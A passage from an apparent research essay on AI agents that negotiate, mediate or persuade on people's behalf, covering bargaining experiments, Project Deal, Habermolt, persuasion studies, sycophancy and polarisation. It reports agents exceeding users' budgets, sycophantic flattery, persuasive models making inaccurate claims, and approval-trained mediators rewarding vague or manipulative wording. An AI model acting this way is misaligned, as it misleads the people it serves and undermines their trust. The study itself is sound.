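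Every agent in the competition used the same model, but in other negotiations one side may have a better model than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over the prices of real cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

To work out what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers looked at 39 cases in which every pairing of models had agreed on a price. The baseline was deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Buyers who used a weaker model against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more than the baseline, and sellers who did so took in 7–14% less. The sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger proportion because their costs stayed the same.

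Some agents also ignored their instructions. The buyer's agent accepted a price above its budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Other agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets won smaller discounts, partly because a buyer with a small budget can only complete a purchase at a low price.

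These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But better models won't necessarily remove the disadvantage of having the weaker agent, because that depends on the gap between the two sides' agents.

### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap when agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and an agent running on its Claude models. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then made 186 deals among themselves, worth just over $4,000, without asking anyone for approval. The employees met to hand over the goods.

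Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the company's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

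People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Before telling participants which model they had, Anthropic asked them to rate how fair each deal was, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku, the weaker model, averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did. Chance could easily produce that split, although a larger group might have shown a real preference.

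The participants had volunteered to test their own employer's product, and a difference of two or three dollars is easy to miss. But they saw the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one. Someone whose agent negotiated a compromise on euthanasia would have even less information, because there would be no price to compare.

### Bargaining in large groups

Krier imagines thousands of delegates making deals at once. In an experiment described on the economist Alex Imas's blog, Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could do this by barter. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. Barter worked between a few agents, but the success rate fell below 50% with 8–12 agents. To trade, an agent had to find a partner that had what it wanted and wanted what it had. The number of possible pairs grows from 66 with 12 agents to almost 500,000 with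 1,000.

A central planner improved the results slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much. The agents never used the IOUs as money, although their conversations showed they understood why this would help. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange where agents could make bids and offers in money, the success rate rose to 100%.

Moral trade is a form of barter, so it can fail when no two groups each want what the other can offer. Suppose opponents of euthanasia want a concession from its supporters, the supporters want one from a group of farmers, and the farmers want one from the opponents of euthanasia. No two of these groups can make a deal, though all three together could. Money would solve this problem for ordinary goods, but Ginges and colleagues found that offering money can make people angrier when the dispute concerns something they hold sacred. A program given every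 group's terms could search for three-way deals, but the groups would first have to state their terms honestly, and they have reasons not to.

### Congestion and dependence on platforms

The economic case for agents is that they lower transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can compare thousands of options, hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than a person's time. It could also collect detailed information about preferences. That would help because some of the best methods for matching workers with employers need each side to rank every option, which few people have the patience to do.

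But when agents make a task almost effortless, people may do too much of it. If every applicant has an agent that sends out hundreds of tailored applications, employers have more to read and find it harder to pick the right person. Public consultations could have the same problem. If everybody has an agent that can write a long letter to the council, officials can no longer tell who feels strongly. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to respond by charging for posts or requiring proof of identity. A charge might deter spam in a marketplace, but in a debate about values it would also keep out people who can't afford it.

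Users may also depend on whoever supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent is convenient and has access to more of the platform's data, but it may steer users towards what suits the platform, and they can't easily take it elsewhere. Platforms could also block outside agents. A person who had spent months explaining their moral views to one company's agent might then have to start again with another's.

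### AI representatives in a deliberation

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents exchange opinions instead of haggling over prices, which is closer to a dispute about values. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

An agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a text file called its memory. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and can add a statement of its own. The Schulze rule then determines the winning statement. Users don't have to approve anything in advance, but they can edit or withdraw their agent's contributions at any time. A weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to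 have misrepresented them.

Low and colleagues cite a definition under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. They didn't test this directly, but measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where texts with identical meanings score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with more information about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

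Where the agents lacked information, they may have defaulted to the underlying model's typical output on the topic. The comparison is rough, though, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who asked for an interview may already have had more distinctive views.

Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but they were absent when their agents wrote the opinions, and some may never have read them.

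AI judges are not yet a good substitute for asking the users. Low and colleagues had two AI models judge, from each user's profile, which of two group statements represented that user better. One statement came from a prompt with instructions to be specific, and the other came from a standard prompt. One judge chose the specific statement in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other chose it in 87%.

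### When people haven't made up their minds

In the price tests, researchers gave each agent a fixed goal and could check the result against it. But people often haven't settled their views on moral questions, and talking to someone who disagrees may change those views.

In the earlier example of three voters choosing a law on euthanasia, discussion changed Ruth's second choice, and a compromise could then beat both other options. Suppose the three had instead sent agents, each with a perfect record of its user's original views. Ruth's agent would have used her old ranking, and no option would have beaten both others.

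By the definition that Low and colleagues cite, a faithful agent would have had to reach the outcome Ruth would have reached had she been there. To do that, it would have had to predict that she would change her mind, and then give up a position she still held. It could instead have taken the argument to her and asked what she thought. That would have been safer, but it would have used some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

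When a user edits an opinion, Habermolt also can't detect whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. An edit can update the agent's memory for future discussions, but it doesn't correct similar opinions that the agent has already submitted elsewhere.

Agents could help people work out what they want. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that notices a home buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, and asks whether natural light and green space matter to them. But agents can guess a person's tastes correctly and still act against their interests. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

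Inferring values from behaviour is riskier, because people often don't live up to their values. If someone eats meat but believes it is wrong, an agent that studied her shopping might conclude that she cares little about animals, and trade away protections for them to get her something else. An interview could prevent this mistake, but only if she took the time to answer questions on each subject the agent would negotiate.

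## When is agreement reached with AI genuine, and when is it manufactured?

Manufactured agreement is agreement produced by influence that people would reject if they understood it. In text conversations, AI now changes people's opinions more than expert debaters and professional canvassers do, so an AI mediator could unite a group by influencing its members in ways they wouldn't approve of. But people also change their minds because someone shows them good evidence, and agreement reached that way is genuine. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from an opinion survey without also knowing how people came to agree.

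### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

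The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on paid time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, ordinary online workers, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers. The table gives each group's effect on opinion in percentage points, compared with the control group:

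| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight extra hours practising against it. An AI mediator that writes one short statement for a group would therefore have less of this advantage than a chatbot that talks to each member at length.

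The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, compared with the control group.

Most of these effects faded. When 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

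A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a society's beliefs for long. But a temporary shift could still lead to a permanent decision if a group signs a binding agreement on the day it talks to the AI, before its members have had time to reconsider.

### More claims, less accuracy

In earlier experiments on how AI persuades, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model was arguing for. About 40% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

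Giving the models personal information about their listeners made them less than half a point more persuasive on average, although many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Larger models were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added about 1.6 points. The training that developers do after this initial stage could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

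The model was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. It then moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's own moral values worked less well than this basic instruction.

The models' accuracy often fell as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

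False claims don't seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. AI's errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims. An honest AI could then be just as persuasive, if its developers could keep it accurate while it made as many claims.

Listeners don't reliably catch the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

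Agreement based on an AI's factual errors may not last. If an opponent of euthanasia accepts a bill because an AI told her, using an invented figure, that relatives rarely pressure patients, she may withdraw her support when she learns the real figure.

### Influence without an argument

People have less reason to be on guard with a tool that helps them write than with a debater, who they can see wants to change their mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that only offered ways to continue their sentences, and its suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

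A chatbot may persuade people even when it hasn't been instructed to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views.

Coordination tools write a great deal on people's behalf. Some participants in the Habermas Machine experiments who preferred the group statement to their own paragraph may have adopted its view because it was well written and presented as their group's. Similarly, a Habermolt user who leaves her agent's opinion unedited may have come to agree with it because she read it as her own.

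### When persuasion corrects a mistake

Persuasion by AI can also leave people with more accurate beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then responded to their reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the AI's claims and rated nearly all of them true.

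This is some of the best evidence that AI can help people correct their errors. The believers had usually heard the case for the theory already, and the AI gave detailed answers that few friends or relatives could have given. Such answers are not manipulation just because a machine gave them.

But the same technique works in the other direction. Costello and other colleagues later reported, in a paper cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, that language models can also effectively convince people to *believe* conspiracy theories. So when someone changes their mind after hearing what looked like evidence, we can't tell whether the change was an improvement without checking the evidence.

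A fact-checker can rate claims about a conspiracy theory because there is a fact about whether, for example, the moon landings took place. The same check wouldn't work for the claim that a competent adult is entitled to decide when to die, so the conspiracy experiments don't show what a good change of mind would look like once people disagree only about values.

A fair assessment would also compare AI with ordinary political advocacy, not just with an ideal discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much of this advocacy is selective or misleading. Some of the models in their 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. If an accurate AI replaced a misleading leaflet, people's opinions might be better founded even though the AI influenced them more.

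### Tests of genuine agreement

Five questions would help to separate genuine agreement from the manufactured kind:

1. Were the claims that changed people's minds true?
2. Did people know what the tool was trying to do?
3. Did they hear the best case for the other side?
4. Did they still agree weeks or months later?
5. Did they still endorse the agreement after learning how the tool had influenced them?

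The political persuasion experiments do badly on these tests, which is unsurprising, since the researchers designed them to measure influence. Many of the claims were false. In the 2026 experiments, people didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. They could argue back, but nobody else put the opposing case. Only about 14% of the AI's effect on opinion remained at the final survey.

The Habermas Machine has a mixed record, and the conspiracy study does better, at least on truth and persistence. Participants using the Habermas Machine saw and could criticise statements built from opinions on both sides, so they met some opposing arguments. But the case against their view was only as good as the four other people in the group could make it in a short paragraph. Tessler and colleagues say they deliberately designed the system to combine opinions fairly without considering their quality,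 so a false claim in someone's paragraph could pass into the group statement. The researchers also measured opinions only on the day.

None of these studies reports whether people still endorsed their new opinions after being told fully how the AI had influenced them. This fifth test is the closest to the definition of manufactured agreement, and it would be easy to add. After a group had agreed, the researchers could show its members the tool's instructions, the statements it had rejected, and how each member's position had moved, and then ask them to vote again.

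Such an experiment would need a comparison group. Some people distrust anything an algorithm produces, even when it outperforms a person, and they might reject a fair agreement after learning how a machine reached it. Researchers could give other groups an equally detailed account of a human mediator's methods. If far more people withdrew their support in the AI groups, the researchers would have to find out whether those people objected to what the AI had done or to its being an AI. Labelling a message as AI-written would not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels haven't been found to make messages less persuasive, but people who see only a label don't learn what the AI was told to achieve.

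All five tests can give the wrong answer. An AI could pass the first by making only true claims, even if it chose them to favour one side. Persistence can mislead in both directions. Propaganda can keep a false belief alive for decades, while participants in the America in One Room event eventually drifted back from opinions they had formed in good conditions.

Even if people approve of an AI's influence after learning how it worked, their agreement may not be genuine, because they are judging the influence by the values it gave them. Suppose an AI turns an opponent of euthanasia into a supporter by showing her only stories of patients who died in pain. When she learns this, she may say she is glad because she now thinks the cause is right, though she would have objected before she changed her mind.

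Members could reduce this problem by deciding, before a mediation starts, what kinds of influence they would accept. They might allow the AI to correct factual errors and restate other members' reasons more clearly, but forbid it to flatter them or hide an argument. An auditor could then check the record of the mediation against these rules. The members wouldn't foresee every method of influence, but they would at least have set the standard before the AI could change it.

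### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Some philosophers object to the Habermas Machine even if it never misleads anyone. They think people who build a system to produce agreement misunderstand what deliberation is for.

The machine's developers named it after Jürgen Habermas, who they said had proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that this misreads Habermas. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their own position. But they may finish without agreeing, and any decision they reach must stay open to challenge. Habermas called consensus "unattainable". The machine always ends with a group statement. In Palomo Hernández's view, this means the process has to produce agreement and cannot end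 with a finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable.

He also objects that the participants never defend their views to one another. He thinks deliberation should help people work out what they ought to prefer, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them. The developers also removed questions they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive responses. That is understandable in an experiment with paid volunteers, but it means the results don't cover some of the most bitter disputes.

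Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises concerns about people's autonomy and the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), adds that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. He fears that the AI may produce wording that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved, creating an illusion of consensus. People who see the AI as neutral may also examine its statements less critically.

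Tessler and colleagues answer some of these concerns. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, and say that an AI mediator should not force opinions together or manipulate anyone. By common ground they mean what people will accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe it deeply. A group statement could record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and so prepare them for a vote or a negotiation. Participants in the experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. The training method also supports the developers' case, since they trained the machine on which statements people liked, not on how far it could move their opinions.

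The reply about proposals is good, because a statement that sets out a disagreement clearly is useful and nothing in the machine's design prevents it from writing one. Feeling no pressure is weaker evidence. People in the persuasion experiments were poor at recognising false claims, and someone who has been influenced skilfully may not feel pressured.

The philosophers' objection matters more for some tasks than for others. A council that has to set a budget by Friday needs a text that most members can accept, and may reasonably ask a mediator to look for one. People deciding which values should guide the long-run future also need to know where they disagree. A tool that always returned an agreed statement could hide those disagreements, which may be the most important result.

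Designers could guard against this. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every group statement include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. It also suggests regenerating the statement without one person's contribution to see which parts depended on it. Neither proposal has been tested on real groups, but both would give people something specific to challenge.

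### What training on approval rewards

Tessler and colleagues designed the Habermas Machine to maximise "group approval ratings", according to the summary of their 2024 paper. A system built for that goal can become persuasive even if its developers don't intend it to, because persuasion is one of several ways to raise approval.

Suppose a group divided over euthanasia rates three statements from 1 to 7:

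| Statement | Average rating | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Permits euthanasia for the terminally ill and lets doctors refuse | 5 | The members understand the terms and can live with them |
| Says that everyone deserves dignity and compassion at the end of life | 6 | Each side reads its own position into the words |
| Has the same terms as the first, but adds a moving story and leaves out the risk of pressure on patients | 6 | Some opponents changed their minds while reading |

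The training data would contain only the ratings. A system trained on them would favour the second and third statements over the first, although the second settles nothing and the third gained its extra point by influencing its raters.

The Habermas Machine also selects its statements in much the same way as AI trained to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, and accuracy fell slightly across the models trained this way. The Habermas Machine predicts how people will rank its statements, not how far their opinions will move, but the two predictions will overlap if people rank a statement highly because it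 has just convinced them.

Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between a statement's slant and the direction in which opinions moved, so there is no sign that slanted statements swayed people much. The statements were also short, and a written message persuades less than a conversation. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that a 200-word message from an AI moved opinions by about seven points. A more capable model trained towards the same goal might produce persuasive wording that the original did not, so developers would have to repeat the check for each new version.

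Vagueness is easier to detect. After the members approve a statement, a researcher could ask each of them separately what it implies in ten specific cases. Would it allow a patient with early dementia to choose euthanasia? Would it require a religious hospital to refer patients elsewhere? If supporters and opponents give different answers, they have agreed only on the wording.

Developers could also reward a statement only if the members who approved it agreed about those cases, and withdraw the reward if a fact-checker found a false claim in it. That would probably lower the machine's approval ratings, which a company competing for customers might be reluctant to accept. The charity study showed that people can prefer having an AI facilitator even when it doesn't help them agree.

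### Why a later poll couldn't settle the matter

Supporters of deferral might hope to measure their success directly. If 55% of people support a certain principle for governing AI today, and 85% support it in thirty years, after most of them have used AI mediators, that would look like convergence.

The poll would give the same result whether people had come to share a view by correcting their mistakes and hearing the best arguments on each side, or had spent thirty years with assistants that all leaned the same way. The assistants might lean that way by design or because their developers had trained them on similar data. In both cases, respondents would sincerely say they supported the principle, and most could give reasons.

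Repeating the poll wouldn't help much, because people who talk to an AI regularly can have its influence renewed before it fades. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation moves their opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. Just before the next conversation, the remaining shift would be 4 points after the first month, 5.6 after the second, and eventually about 6.7. It would look like a stable opinion for as long as the conversations continued. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

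Evidence from outside the poll could help distinguish between the two histories. If some people stopped using the tools for several months and their support fell back towards 55%, the agreement had probably depended on constant reinforcement. If their support held, that would count in favour of genuine convergence, although they would still be living among people who used the tools.

A second comparison would use mediators from developers with different aims. If groups reached the same conclusion whichever mediator they used, one developer's choices would be less likely to explain it, though the mediators could still share a bias. If each group ended up with the view its mediator favoured, the agreement within the groups would be weak evidence that their members genuinely agreed.

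Researchers would have to prepare for these comparisons early. They would need a record of what people believed before the tools became common, access to each developer's instructions and training goals, and some groups that had reached their views without AI or with a different system. If everyone had used the same mediator for thirty years and its developer had kept no records, people would find it very hard to work out why they agreed.

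## Could AI tools harden factions?

AI can also bring together people on only one side of a dispute. If a million opponents of euthanasia became surer of their case and closer to one another, they would agree more among themselves but might be less willing to negotiate with the other side.

A faction can harden in three ways. Its members can become more extreme or more certain in their opinions, dislike the other side more, or organise better, with shared demands and a plan for winning them. One can happen without the others. For example, X's algorithmic feed changed people's opinions but not their feelings about the other party.

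Experiments have shown that chatbots designed to flatter can harden opinions, and that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other. AI mediation inside one camp might make this worse, each faction might gather around its own AI adviser, and AI delegates might harden disputes by keeping opponents apart, but these are still conjectures. In other experiments, chatbots reduced hostility between parties, at least for a while.

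### Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun rights and abortion (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme opinions and felt more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots hardened opinions mainly by presenting one-sided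 facts, and people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them.

Ordinary chatbots seem to be less of a problem. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. The hardening came from models that Rathje's team had made explicitly sycophantic.

In their own experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

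The ordinary chatbot flattered people and offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as when people decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that talking to the AI would push people further apart.

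The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user hadn't considered. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral tasks, which is encouraging. But most participants were probably new to these decisions. Someone who has argued about euthanasia for years has already heard the main points on both sides, so a chatbot would have less to teach her and its flattery might matter more.

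The two teams also seem to disagree about what users want. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both can be right if people like validation only up to a point. Companies would then have little reason to make chatbots much more flattering or to sell ones that challenge people. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

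Some researchers are building chatbots that challenge people's views. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, which has a mode that argues against the user's position on a ballot measure. A study of its effects on voters is under way.

Flattery could also make compromise harder without changing anyone's opinion. In Cheng and colleagues' published experiments, sycophantic AI left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In one experiment, which an earlier version of the paper (2025) describes, people discussed a real conflict they had had with someone over eight rounds with an AI. That experiment compared sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, so it didn't test whether people would have behaved better with no AI. The conflicts were also personal. But political opponents need to admit fault too, and in Ginges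 and colleagues' surveys, symbolic concessions reduced anger over a peace deal, while offers of money increased it.

### Discussion among the like-minded

People can become more extreme without AI. In group polarization, people who discuss an issue with others who lean the same way tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. *The Empty Chair* (2025) summarises an example that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and colleagues observed at an event in Colorado. After discussing three political issues, liberal participants had moved to the left and conservative participants to the right.

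Discussion can make a like-minded group's views more extreme, partly because the arguments its members share mostly favour one side. Suppose five opponents of euthanasia each know a different argument against it, and all five know the same argument for it. After an honest discussion, each knows five arguments against and still only one in favour. People may also grow more confident when others agree with them, or take a stronger position to show that they belong.

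Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiment on self-reflection. In groups that began without opposing views, the average member moved from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (the strongest view either way). In groups with members on both sides, the average barely changed, from 1.92 to 1.96.

Reflecting with an AI beforehand didn't clearly prevent this. Members of one-sided groups became more extreme by 0.24 points if they had talked to the AI and by 0.36 if they had watched the unrelated video, but chance could explain the difference. Li and colleagues also hadn't set out to study one-sided groups. These formed because too few people held the minority view on some topics, so the comparison with mixed groups is less reliable than a randomised one.

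An AI mediator working inside one camp might strengthen the effect. The Habermas Machine, for example, would receive opinions and critiques from only one side, and could return that side's arguments in clearer prose than any member had written. But a designer could also have the AI voice perspectives that the group lacks. *The Empty Chair* explores this use of language models, and cites evidence that even like-minded groups can become less extreme if the discussion has the right structure.

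Simulations don't settle which effect would win:

- In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), adding a neutral AI moved like-minded groups towards more moderate positions.
- In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of AI agents from the same party rarely became more extreme until a neutral agent joined them. They then did so in some debates, including one between Republican agents on illegal immigration.
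- In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), discussion didn't polarise groups of AI agents at all. In the groups with the widest range of opinions, the agreed position moved 0.58 points towards the centre.

Real people polarise in like-minded groups. If simulated people often don't, a simulation is a poor test of whether a mediator would polarise real people further.

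A mediator could also organise a faction without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose the opponents of euthanasia include churches that want a complete ban, disability groups that want strict safeguards, and doctors who want the right to refuse. An AI could help them agree on one list of demands within days. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that predicts how much each of 90 interviewees would support a draft policy, and updates the predictions as the user rewrites it. The tool is meant to teach students to find consensus, but a campaign could use a similar one to find demands its own side would unite behind.

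Better organisation wouldn't necessarily prevent a deal. Supporters of euthanasia would have a single coalition to negotiate with, and it might be able to persuade its members to accept the result. But supporters could no longer reach a separate agreement with the doctors, and the churches might insist that the coalition accept nothing short of a ban. The outcome would depend on how the coalition made decisions, which experiments on individual opinions can't show.

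### Choosing an AI adviser

People who want an impartial adviser may choose a partisan one without realising it. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. If people choose their everyday assistants this way, each faction could come to trust AI that supports its own views and dismiss AI that its opponents use.

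Surveys show a growing political divide over AI, but not yet over which AI to consult. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties hadn't differed meaningfully. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in another poll, which had found much the same views of AI companies in both parties in 2024.

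In 2024, Democrats also had more confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, but by 2026 they had less. The share who lacked confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that time, so many people were probably judging the government more than the technology.

The parties differ less in how they expect to use AI. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 60% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 68% of independents said they were very unlikely to use it to learn about candidates. These figures don't show whether those who do use it will choose different chatbots.

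The same AI assistant can give different answers to different people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six companies' systems with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. The effect of that identity varied between systems. Anthropic's Claude refused to answer most users but engaged more often with conservatives, without adapting its answers to suit them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) ran a similar test on ChatGPT, entering statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters and then asking about other subjects. ChatGPT's answers varied with the political views it had inferred.

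These audits show that factions can receive different advice from the same product, but not that the advice hardens anyone's opinions. An assistant that explains a policy differently to each side might even help both understand it.

### People who refuse to take part

Distrust of AI could also divide people by keeping some out of the discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. They randomly described each task as done by a human or an AI, and asked people how interested they would be in taking part.

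People were less interested in joining a deliberation when an AI ran it. The difference was 0.30 points, which is small given that the average answer was about 4 and answers typically differed from it by about 2. The drop was concentrated among people who saw few benefits or large risks in AI, while those with favourable views of AI were about as willing to join either kind of deliberation. People didn't mind AI checking facts, but they were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions, organised arguments or combined opinions, which are the main jobs of an AI mediator.

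Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in who takes part, separate from those of income and education. This divide could harden a faction if people who distrust AI tended to take the same side in a dispute. Suppose most people who distrust AI also oppose euthanasia. If they stayed away from an AI-mediated discussion, the resulting statement would omit the views of many opponents, who would have good reason to reject it. They might also see the mediator as a tool of the other side. Nobody has shown this happening in a real deliberation.

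The survey asked about hypothetical events, and people may feel differently once they have tried the tools. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that most people have to decide whether to join before they have used the tools. Evidence from political campaigning is mixed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that using AI to contact people in the United States and Britain didn't make them less willing to participate, but it did make them think worse of the organisation, and they were more inclined to avoid its future campaigns.

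### Delegates in place of people

AI agents that negotiate for people could harden a dispute by representing them faithfully. In the earlier example of three voters, an agent that kept to Ruth's original ranking would have blocked the compromise. If agents handled every negotiation, users might never hear their opponents explain why they care about the issue.

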